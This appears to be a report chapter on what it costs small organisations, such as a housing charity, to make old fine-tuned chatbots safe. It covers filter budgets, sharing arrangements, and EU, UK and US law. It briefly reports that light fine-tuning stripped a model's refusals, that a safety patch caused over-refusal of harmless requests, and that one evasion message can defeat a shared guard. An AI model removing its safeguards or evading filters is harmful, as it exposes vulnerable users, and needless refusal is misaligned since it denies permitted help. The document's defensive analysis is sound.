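In June 2026, 28% of UK businesses with fewer than ten staff used at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more, according to the ONS, the UK's statistics office. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, named by about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 staff. Only 11% of firms with ten or more staff had given AI training to more than half of their workforce. Around 2% of the smallest businesses had recruited people with AI skills, compared with 10% of the largest.

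*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), analyses Eurostat's 2025 data on EU firms. Only 11.1% of the firms surveyed had considered AI but didn't use it. Of these, 70.31% lacked expertise, 53.61% found the legal consequences unclear and 52.72% worried about data protection. The firms that named expertise made up 7.76% of all firms surveyed. The survey left out firms with fewer than ten staff. It also asked only non-users about barriers, so it can't show what firms with a working chatbot lack.

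Cost is a minor barrier in the official statistics. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that only 5.67% of firms with 50 to 249 staff in the same Eurostat data gave it as a reason for not using AI. The ONS found between 7% and 14%, depending on firm size. Yet in Enterprise Nation's *One in five small businesses regularly use AI*, 53% of small UK firms named cost and 46% named lack of skills. Part of the gap probably comes from which firms were surveyed and how the question was worded. The official percentages also include many firms that have never tried to use AI and so never had to pay for it.

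*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,018 small firms in 12 countries about digital tools in general. Nearly three-quarters had fewer than ten staff. The most common problems were maintenance costs (39%), lack of time for training (38%) and hardware costs (37%), while 13% had difficulty with laws and regulations. The survey reached firms through online platforms such as Amazon, so its sample doesn't represent small firms as a whole, and its 61% rate of AI use is almost certainly too high. A representative survey in the OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* found that 31% of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries used generative AI in 2024.

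More charities use AI than manage its risks. Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026) reports on a survey of 807 UK charity representatives, 79% of whom said their organisations routinely used AI. But 44% were doing nothing to manage its risks, only 36% of small charities had an AI policy, and a third of boards had poor AI skills. Charities that answer a survey about digital skills may be more interested in the subject than those that don't.

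These surveys contain very little about safety work. The ONS reports on AI use, barriers and training, but not on whether firms test their systems' answers. Bianchini and colleagues asked about security measures such as passwords and access reviews, and found that 46% of firms had few or none. The closest question is in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It found that 24% of businesses and 27% of charities that used, were adopting or were considering AI had cyber security practices for its risks. An organisation could have such practices without checking whether its chatbot gives the correct eviction deadlines.

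There is even less evidence about small public bodies. The ONS survey excludes public administration and publicly provided health and education, so its figures don't cover a town council or a state school with a chatbot.

### Five kinds of cost

The price of a filter is only one part of what a fix costs.

| Cost | What it covers | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Training a guard or patch; installing it and writing the policy | Training a patch: each new parent model. Installation and policy: each organisation |
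| Running | Computing power or a supplier's fee | Each message |
| Testing | Writing prompts, sending them and marking the answers | Each organisation's setup, and each major change to it |
| Reviewing | Staff time spent on alerts | Each message, and the filter's rate of false alarms |
| Maintaining | Updates, new policies, short repeat tests and rollback practice | Each organisation, every month |

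A free guard saves a small organisation the large cost of training one, which a charity of 12 people could not do itself. The charity still has to install the guard, write a policy for it, test it and deal with its alerts. A free patch can't be used at all if it was made for a different parent model.

The yearly cost can be written as

$$C = F + 12m + N(c + a\,t\,w),$$

where $F$ is the one-off cost, $m$ the monthly upkeep and $N$ the number of messages a year. Each message costs $c$ to check, a share $a$ of messages raise an alert, and each alert takes $t$ hours at a wage of $w$.

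At the middle threshold, the charity's guard flags 57 of 2,000 messages a day, so $a$ is 2.85%. Each alert takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours. If an hour of staff time costs €20, the average cost of review is

$$0.0285 \times 0.05 \times 20 = €0.0285$$

per message. Suppose a commercial moderation service charges €0.50 per thousand checks, and the charity checks both the message and the reply. That adds only €0.001. Staff review then costs more than 28 times as much as the filter, and it would still be the larger cost if the supplier charged ten times the price.

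### Three budgets for the charity

The budgets below cover the first year. Besides the wage and the moderation fee, they assume €1,200 for a graphics card and €0.25 per unit of electricity. All are round figures for illustration, not suppliers' quotes, so a real organisation should use its own.

The first budget covers a longer system prompt, a rate limit and a hosted moderation service. The second replaces the hosted service with a small guard model in the office. The third adds a published patch and uses 500 test prompts instead of the 100 in the first two. Each prompt takes three minutes to write, and the charity sends it three times to both the old and the new service. Marking each answer takes 20 seconds, so testing takes about eight hours with 100 prompts and 42 hours with 500.

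| First-year cost | Instructions, limits and hosted moderation | Small guard in the office | Guard, patch and large test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 20 hours | 30 hours | 50 hours |
| First test | 8 hours | 8 hours | 42 hours |
| Upkeep | 36 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Fees, hardware and electricity | €0–730 | €1,419 | €1,419 |
| Cost before reviewing alerts | €1,280–2,010 | €3,139 | €4,699 |
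| Reviewing alerts | 1,040 hours, €20,800 | 1,040 hours, €20,800 | 1,040 hours, €20,800 |
| Total | €22,080–22,810 | €23,939 | €25,499 |

Reviewing alerts makes up 82% to 94% of each total. The 40 false alarms a day take two hours to review, which adds up to 730 hours and €14,600 a year. The 17 correct alerts a day take another 310 hours a year. Together they would take up about three-fifths of a full-time post. Some of that time is well spent, because a tenant in danger needs a person to read the message. The budgets assume that all the filters make the same mistakes, but real filters won't. A guard with half as many false alarms would save €7,300 a year, far more than the charity could save by finding a cheaper supplier.

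The two-threshold arrangement described earlier would cut review to about 712 hours a year, though answering calls from people the filter wrongly blocked would take up some of the time saved.

A patch doesn't reduce the number of alerts at the same threshold, because the guard flags a tenant's message before the model answers it. The patch could pay for itself if it let the charity raise the threshold. At the high threshold, the guard raises only 18 alerts a day, which saves about €14,200 a year, but it misses eight harmful messages a day instead of three. If the model complies with 38% of them, it gives three harmful answers a day instead of about one. The patch would have to cut that compliance rate to about 14% to get back to one.

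That is probably beyond the Safety Direction Adapter, and TRACE still needs to be tested on other people's fine-tunes. Even a successful patch wouldn't justify a higher threshold for messages about self-harm, because a refusal doesn't help a suicidal tenant.

An advice centre with less traffic, receiving 100 messages a day, would spend about 52 hours a year on alerts at the same error rates, but setting up, testing and maintaining the three fixes would take 64, 86 and 164 hours. Shared tests and installation guides would therefore help the advice centre most, while the charity needs a more accurate filter.

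### The privacy price of a hosted filter

The hosted service is the cheapest of the three options, but it would reduce tenants' privacy. An outside company would receive 2,000 messages a day, some about debt, illness or violence, along with the chatbot's replies. Charity Excellence's *AI Future Charity Report Part 1 April 2026* (2026) found that data protection was charities' biggest single concern about AI. Yet DSIT found that only 9% of charities had formally reviewed the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

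Before sending anything, the charity should find out whether the supplier stores messages, for how long and in which country, who can read them, and whether the supplier trains models on them. It should have the answers written into the contract. Software can remove names and addresses first, but a tenant who writes that her former partner drives the school bus in a small village is still easy to identify.

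The charity could also run a small guard in the office at the low threshold and send only the flagged messages to the hosted service. That would reduce the number sent from 2,000 a day to 177, but those 177 would probably include most of the messages about violence and self-harm, which tenants would least want the charity to share.

The office guard avoids this problem for an extra €1,100 to €1,900 in the first year. The difference shrinks once the charity has bought the hardware. The charity may not need the graphics card if one of the smallest guards fits on its existing machine. The second budget seems worth the extra cost for a service that handles tenants' private troubles, but a museum whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours could reasonably choose the first.

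### Ways to share the cost

Several organisations already give away parts of a fix, but fewer offer to do the work that remains.

| Arrangement | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Free moderation | OpenAI's moderation service for developers | A long-term promise that such a service will stay free |
| Open tools | Guard models, Coop for reviewing alerts, Model Risk Bench for testing | Shared staff who install and maintain them for small organisations |
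| One patch per model family | Research versions such as TRACE and the Safety Direction Adapter | A maintained collection of patches, tested on other people's fine-tunes |
| Testing by sector bodies | General advice and training | A private test set that a sector body runs for its members |
| Public test facilities | EU facilities for particular industries; free testing software | A public laboratory that tests a small charity's chatbot on request |
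| Safety included by the host | Default filters on some large cloud services | A correction for each customer's own fine-tune |

Free moderation services suit organisations with little technical skill, because connecting to one takes less work than installing a guard. OpenAI's service has the usual limits of fixed categories, and the company can change it or start charging for it. A charity that uses it should at least know which guard it would use instead.

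ROOST's review tool, Coop, would give the charity more control, but somebody would have to install it, and each alert would still take three minutes to review. A spreadsheet may be enough until the charity has more reviewers.

One patch per model family makes economic sense. If 500 organisations run fine-tunes of the same Llama model, one team could train a patch and all 500 could download it. Each organisation would still have to test the patch on its own fine-tune, because a patch that helps most fine-tunes can make others worse. Someone would also have to sign the file, publish corrections and warn users when the patch failed, and a research group has little reason to keep doing that for years after finishing its paper.

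Testing by sector bodies is probably the most useful proposal for charities. A housing charity working alone would spend 25 hours writing 500 prompts and about eight marking one service's 1,500 answers. If 50 such charities shared the prompts, each would spend half an hour on its share of the writing, which would cut its total from 33 hours to about nine. The sector body would need to keep the prompts private so that they stay held out, and add others for local deadlines and languages.

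Charities can't count on this help yet. Zoe Amar, the survey's co-author, told Ballam (2026) in *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* that "there's no ecosystem in place to support charities" as they progress. Funders could change that fairly cheaply by paying for shared tests, since one shared test costs far less than 50 separate ones.

Public testing facilities are less suited to what the charity needs. The EU helps fund places where companies can test AI for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities, but they weren't designed for a tenants' advice chatbot. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on language models. Inspect can send the charity's questions to the chatbot and record the answers, but someone who knows housing law still has to write the questions.

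A host is often best placed to provide safety, because it can install a filter once for thousands of customers. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, applies content filters by default to many of the models it serves. Hosts could also attach a network like HyperSafe to each customer's fine-tune. These measures don't help an organisation that runs the model on its own machine.

If 500 charities use the same guard, an attacker who finds a message that gets past it can use that message against all of them. The sector body would need a way to warn its members quickly, and each charity should keep its own limits on what its chatbot can access.

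### Would a current hosted model be better?

Instead of doing this work, a small organisation could replace its old model with a current one rented from a large company and leave safety to that company.

The argument is strong on price. Suppose each of the charity's messages uses 1,500 input tokens, including instructions and housing advice, and 300 output tokens. At €0.50 per million input tokens and €2 per million output tokens, a small hosted model would cost about €990 a year. A model ten times as expensive would cost €9,900, still less than half of what the charity would spend reviewing alerts. Moving would take the 150 hours estimated earlier, or €3,000 of staff time.

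A safer model could also reduce the need for a filter. If tests showed that the new model complied with 5% of harmful requests, it would give about one harmful answer a day without a filter. The old model would give about as many with the filter, after staff had read 57 alerts. The charity couldn't cancel all of the review, because it would still need to find tenants in crisis and send them to a person. If it could cancel half, it would save €10,400 a year, more than enough to pay for the move and the cheaper model.

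But the 5% has to come from a test, because models differ as widely as CAISI's comparison showed.

Privacy is the best objection to moving to a hosted model, because the host would receive every conversation. But a charity that already sends every message and reply to a hosted filter has given up most of the privacy that running its own model provides, so it can't consistently reject a hosted model on privacy grounds alone. A charity that runs its guard model in its own office can still make that objection.

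Offline use matters to fewer organisations. A health worker who visits villages without a mobile signal can't use a hosted service there and needs a model that runs on a laptop. The housing charity's tenants reach its chatbot over the internet, so they would gain little from an offline model.

Dependence on one supplier is harder to judge. According to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, European firms buy AI almost entirely from American clouds. If the charity's model were withdrawn suddenly, as Claude Fable 5 was, tenants would be left without answers within hours. The charity can reduce this risk by renting an open-weight model that several hosts offer, so that it can switch hosts and keep the same model. It should also keep its test set and a page of standard answers, since the supplier owns neither.

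Most small organisations with an ordinary online chatbot should therefore test a current hosted model before spending much on an old one. The exceptions are organisations that work offline, handle messages too sensitive to share, or have already paid for extensive checks on the old model. The housing charity has a good reason to keep its messages in the office, so it should also test a newer open-weight model on its own machine. It needs the small guard while it looks for a replacement, but it can put off the patch, which takes an extra 78 hours of work, until a test shows that no replacement is good enough.

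## What the law requires of those who deploy or alter a model

Patching a model can change an organisation's legal duties. In the EU, a company that alters an AI system enough takes on the supplier's duties, and an old system can lose an exemption when its design changes. Elsewhere, courts and legislatures have refused to let chatbot operators blame the software for its mistakes.

These rules differ in legal force. Statutes and EU regulations bind everyone they cover. Official guidelines explain how an authority reads a law, but a court may read it differently. A claim in a lawsuit binds nobody until a court rules on it, and early rulings often decide only whether the case can continue.

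### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of its deadlines and duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks those changes in the text of the Act. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Llama 3.1, and for AI systems, such as a chatbot built on one. Under the Act, a *provider* develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work.

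If the housing charity operated in the EU, it would probably be both the provider and the deployer of its chatbot, because a volunteer built the chatbot for the charity and tenants use it under the charity's name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an organisation that builds someone else's model into a system and puts it into service may be the provider of that system. A charity that rented a finished chatbot under the vendor's name would usually be only a deployer.

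The distinction between provider and deployer matters even for a simple advice chatbot. Article 50 requires the provider to design the chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the first exchange, unless this is obvious. The provider must also mark generated text so that software can detect it, as far as is technically feasible. Deployers have narrower duties. They must label deepfakes and AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They do not have to label the text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The charity would therefore need to label a guide to eviction law that the model wrote and nobody checked.

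According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), these transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026, a date the amendments did not change. However, providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

### High-risk systems

The heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits, and AI safety components in some regulated products. A chatbot that explains housing law is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the charity used the model to decide on a council's behalf who qualifies for emergency housing.

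Suppose a recruitment agency with 40 staff ranks applicants with a tool built on an old Llama model. Once the high-risk rules applied to the tool, Article 26 would require the agency to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- give human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough;
- monitor the tool, and stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk;
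- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell applicants that it uses the tool to make or assist decisions about them.

The agency must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, which is likely with an abandoned tool, the agency must follow the reporting procedure that would normally apply to the provider. The six-month rule would also affect the charity if its system became high-risk, because the charity planned to keep flagged messages for only 30 days. It would need to find out which records count as automatic logs and remove any personal details that don't need to be in them.

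Older models and systems get more time, and sometimes a full exemption.

| Rule | Start date | Treatment of older models and systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff to understand AI | 2 February 2025 | No extra time |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | No extra time |
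| Marking generated content | 2 August 2026 | Systems supplied before that date have until 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made child abuse material and intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | No exemption |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant change in design; systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same exemption and the same 2030 deadline |

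The new bans show that EU law doesn't always require retraining. A provider can break them by supplying an image generator that foreseeably produces the banned material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training as a possible safeguard, but also prompt guardrails, filters and limits on use. They expect safeguards to be reasonable for the particular system and demonstrably effective. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

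### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The charity would fall under the last of these if it turned its advice chatbot into a tool for choosing who gets emergency housing. It would then need technical documentation, risk management, accuracy and security testing, and a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

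The amended article requires the original provider to give a new provider documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and allow technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help they will give its provider. The European Parliament and Council exempt suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models. It's hard to see how a charity that downloaded Llama from a public page could get such an agreement, since it has no contact at Meta to negotiate with. The amendments also allow fines for breaching these two duties, but fining the supplier wouldn't give the charity the missing documents.

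### Relief for small firms

The Act follows the EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, which requires fewer than 250 staff and sets limits on turnover or assets. A charity can qualify if it carries out an economic activity. Even a very small company usually can't qualify if a public body controls it.

Small providers of high-risk systems can use a shorter form for their technical documentation. Those that aren't linked to other companies can also simplify parts of their quality management system, the set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The July 2026 amendments extended some of this relief to somewhat larger firms. The amendments also relaxed the duty to train staff, so that providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

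Fines are lower too. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A large company faces the higher figure and a small one the lower. With a turnover of €2 million, the recruitment agency could pay at most

$$0.03 \times €2{,}000{,}000 = €60{,}000.$$

Most of this relief is for providers. An agency that only deploys a high-risk tool has to oversee it, monitor it and keep logs much as a bank does. The amendments might still save a small council a few days of work on the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies and some private ones must complete. They provide for a questionnaire template and let deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment.

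### Could a safety patch end an older system's exemption?

Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use on the start date, unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, and it can also cover new copies. According to the amendments' preamble, once a provider has lawfully supplied one unit, it may keep supplying the same type and model if the design is unchanged. A vendor could therefore sell a 2024 recruitment tool in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor with a newly designed tool would have to meet all of them.

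The owner of an old system has a reason to leave it unchanged. If a patch counts as a significant change, the provider must bring the whole system up to the current standard, including the conformity assessment. If the recruitment agency makes the change itself, it may become the provider.

The articles of the Act don't define a "significant change". The original preamble treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which is defined as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An exempt system probably never had such an assessment, so there may be no plan to compare the patch with. It's also unclear whether a change that only improves compliance "affects" it.

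The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, states that an update meant to reduce security risk is not a substantial modification if the product's purpose stays the same. A provider could argue that safety patches deserve the same treatment under the AI Act, but that law contains no such statement.

The table gives a cautious reading for the recruitment tool. The high-risk rules have not taken effect yet, so no court has had to apply the test.

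| Change after the start date | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rate limit, or staff review of every rejection | Not significant | The tool's design and purpose stay the same |
| A filter that blocks planted instructions in CVs | Probably not significant | It protects the existing function, unless it often blocks honest applicants |
| A patch to the model's weights | Uncertain | It may change the ranking of applicants as well as the refusals |
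| A different base model | Probably significant | The old test results no longer describe the tool |

The Safety Direction Adapter made fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B less willing to answer harmless requests, and a similar side effect in a patched recruitment tool might affect some applicants more than others. Test results from before and after the patch would be the agency's best evidence that the tool still does the same job just as well.

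The agency can avoid the question by patching the tool before 2 December 2027, because only changes made on or after that date end the exemption. A dated version record would help prove when it made the change. From then on, the agency should start with limits, filters and human review, and take legal advice before altering the weights. It shouldn't leave a dangerous fault in place to keep the exemption, because employment, equality and data protection law apply to the tool even while it is exempt.

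### What the Commission wrote about retraining

According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for those models. Under paragraph 111 of the guidelines, these providers "are not required to conduct retraining or unlearning of models" in certain situations. *Unlearning* means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model.

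| Exact wording of the condition | A possible example |
|---|---|
| "where it is not possible to do this for actions performed in the past" | The maker can't undo its collection of web pages in 2023 |
| "where some of the information about the training data is not available" | Nobody kept a list of the books in the data |
| "where its retrieval would cause the provider disproportionate burden" | Rebuilding the list would mean searching years of old storage |

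The illustrative examples don't come from the guidelines. A provider that relies on one of these conditions must disclose and justify doing so in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the final text with the draft and finds the final version more explicit about what providers of older models do and don't have to do.

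A deployer could easily read too much into the paragraph, which addresses providers of general-purpose models, and the required disclosures concern copyright and training data. The paragraph doesn't permit a housing charity to run a chatbot that leaks case files, nor does it excuse anyone from adding a filter. The European Commission also describes the guidelines as non-binding and limits them to the AI Act, so they don't affect liability under other laws.

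### The one-third test

Someone who alters a general-purpose model can become the provider of the altered version. The Commission applies this only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Its rough indicator is whether the alteration used more than a third as much computation as training the original.

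Llama 3.1 8B took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, so the threshold for altering it is

$$\frac{7.2 \times 10^{23}}{3} = 2.4 \times 10^{23}.$$

Training a patch on 10 million tokens takes at most about

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. That is one 500,000th of the threshold. To reach it, the charity would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, and by the estimate used earlier this would keep one data-centre chip busy for about 19 years. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which makes no difference at this distance.

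For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only operations that contribute directly to updating its weights. Filters, system prompts and steering directions don't update the weights, so they don't count toward the threshold.

A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation went into training the original model uses a substitute threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. The patch is still about 70,000 times below this threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

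The test works well for harmless patches but poorly for dangerous ones. One pass through the 100 ordinary examples that removed many of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals would take about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations at 500 tokens each, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. The European Commission chose computing power because providers can estimate it fairly easily, but calls it an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. The Commission can still consider individual cases, but a small model that has lost its refusals hasn't gained any general abilities and may never have posed a systemic risk, so whoever altered it would probably escape these duties under either approach.

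The guidelines also leave some doubt about who counts as the modifier when a company fine-tunes a model through a vendor's service. The answer may depend on who controls the weights, so a customer that never receives them has a good argument that it isn't the modifier.

Law firms differ on whether a modification that crosses the threshold creates a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) and Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* treat the result as a new model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) finds that the guidelines seem to avoid calling it one, but expects the rules to apply to the modification anyway. Mishcon de Reya adds that the modifier must comply immediately and can't use the extra time allowed for older models. The original maker is in a better position, because the Commission treats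 the maker's own later versions as the same model.

A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and training data, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case, it also takes on the heavier duties for such models and must notify the Commission. Almost no small organisation will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects few modifications to do so at present.

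The one-third test doesn't determine whether a deployer has substantially modified a high-risk system. If the agency made a tiny patch to the recruitment tool, it could have none of a model provider's duties but still become the tool's provider.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that a company first supplies or puts into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases, including when it is excessively difficult, for technical reasons, for the claimant to prove one.

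The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. A tenant who missed a court date because of the charity's chatbot might therefore get no compensation under the directive for the cost of moving. The directive would be more likely to cover a claim that the chatbot's replies made a suicidal tenant's condition worse.

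Even then, a chatbot's bad advice may not count as a product defect. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice did not make a printed newspaper defective. A court could treat a chatbot differently because it generates its advice through software, which the new directive covers. The charity could also argue that the directive doesn't apply because it doesn't supply the chatbot as a commercial activity.

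A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist when it supplied the product, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from a lack of safety updates that were within its control. The directive doesn't create a general duty to publish updates, but a company that sells a chatbot in 2027 and then stops updating it takes a greater legal risk than it would have under the old rules. The new rules don't cover the original release of Llama 3.1, because it came out in 2024. However, a firm that builds Llama into a new commercial product after the cut-off can't escape liability for that product by arguing that the model was free.

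Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law has its own test for substantial modification, the directive uses that test. Otherwise, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A patch that only reduces harm shouldn't meet this test, but one that made a crisis chatbot refuse to speak to suicidal people might.

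EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Claimants will rely on that national law, so a deployer should check each country's version and start date wherever it operates. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

### State laws in the United States

Several US states have passed laws about particular uses of AI, and some expressly cover people who alter or use a model they didn't train. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that no one could have foreseen it. Utah similarly bars a business from excusing a breach of consumer law by arguing that generative AI made the offending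 statement.

California's SB 243 covers *companion chatbots*, which are built to meet people's social needs over repeated conversations. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services, and they must regularly remind children to take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have crisis procedures and to tell users repeatedly that they are talking to AI.

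The California law excludes bots used only for customer service, so a housing chatbot limited to answering questions about tenancies might not be covered. The law's crisis rules are still a sensible standard for the charity, because tenants may confide in a chatbot whatever its purpose.

Colorado's 2024 act went further, requiring deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination when AI plays a large part in decisions about jobs, housing or loans. The legislature then postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. Summaries of the 2024 version may be out of date, so deployers there are better off reading the current statute.

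Texas has a narrower law, in force since January 2026, that mainly prohibits using AI for specified harmful purposes. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, and corrects it, so owners of old models have a legal reason to test them.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, so deployers should follow them unless a court or Congress blocks them.

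### Two cases about blaming the software

The clearest decision on a chatbot's wrong answer comes from Canada. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. It told him that he could apply after travelling. Another page on the airline's website stated the opposite, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and it saw no reason why the customer should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

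The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada was also dealing with a paying customer, while the charity gives free advice. But the tribunal's reasoning suggests that if the charity's chatbot gives a wrong eviction deadline, having the correct one elsewhere on its website may not protect the charity.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which employers use to screen applicants, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed much of the case to continue. It reasoned that Workday, the software's supplier, could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had handed over part of their hiring decisions to the software.

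In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which let other applicants aged 40 or over join. In July 2025 it ruled that the group could include people screened with HiredScore, AI software that Workday had bought after the events in Mobley's original complaint. The court did not find in any of these rulings that the software discriminated. But the rulings mean that a supplier can't assume only the employer will face a claim, and they don't release employers from their own duties.

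The law is less settled on harm from conversations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims over a teenager's suicide could continue, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. The lawsuits over GPT-4o also rest on unproven allegations.

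### United Kingdom

The UK has no general statute like the AI Act, but existing laws bind deployers. Under UK data protection law, the charity must have a lawful reason to process tenants' messages. It must also keep them secure and assess the risks before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. People also have safeguards against significant decisions made entirely by software, including the right to contest them. The Equality Act prohibits discrimination whether a person or a program makes the decision. A business that misleads consumers through a chatbot can break consumer law.

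The Information Commissioner's Office publishes guidance on applying data protection law to AI. The guidance helps organisations understand their duties, but the duties come from the legislation.

The government's 2025 *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is voluntary, but it addresses old models more directly than most of the statutes. Under the code, developers should supply security updates where they can and have a plan for reducing risk where they can't. They should also treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A developer outside the UK may ignore the code, but the charity can still use it as a list of questions for its next supplier, starting with how long the security updates will last.

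## How responsibility should be divided along the supply chain

The law leaves the housing charity answerable for a model it didn't train and can't fully inspect. Meta no longer supports the model, and the volunteer who fine-tuned it has moved away. Whether this is fair depends on what makes a party responsible.

### Five grounds that come apart

A party may be responsible because it caused a risk, can control it, knows about it, profits from it, or can prevent the harm most cheaply. Economists call the party that can do the last of these the *least-cost avoider*. All five grounds usually point to the manufacturer when a car brake is faulty, but they point to different parties when a model's maker has ended support.

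| Ground | Maker | Modifier | Host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the risk | Trained the model and its refusals | May have weakened the refusals | Only if it changed the model or its filters | Chose the task, the users and the tools |
| Can control it | Before release, but hardly at all afterwards | Until other people copy its version | For every request it serves | For its own service, including the off switch |
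| Knows about it | Knows the training and the test results | Knows what it changed, but often not the effect on safety | May hear of the same fault from many customers | Knows the use and sees the harm |
| Profits from it | Often indirectly, through other products | Sometimes not at all | Through fees | Through sales or saved staff time |
| Can prevent harm most cheaply | For faults that every copy shares | For faults it introduced | For harms that one filter can stop for many customers | For errors in its own subject and for needless access |

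Suppose the chatbot gives a tenant the wrong eviction deadline. The charity knows housing law and can put the correct deadline in the system prompt in five minutes, so it is the least-cost avoider by a wide margin. Now suppose the model fails to refuse harmful requests whenever they are in Somali. If 500 organisations run versions of the model and each takes eight hours to discover the fault, they spend a total of 4,000 hours. A maker that already knew about the fault could write a warning in 20 hours, and each organisation could read it and check its own copy in half an hour, for a total of 270 hours. But if the maker has disbanded the team, nobody is left to write the warning.

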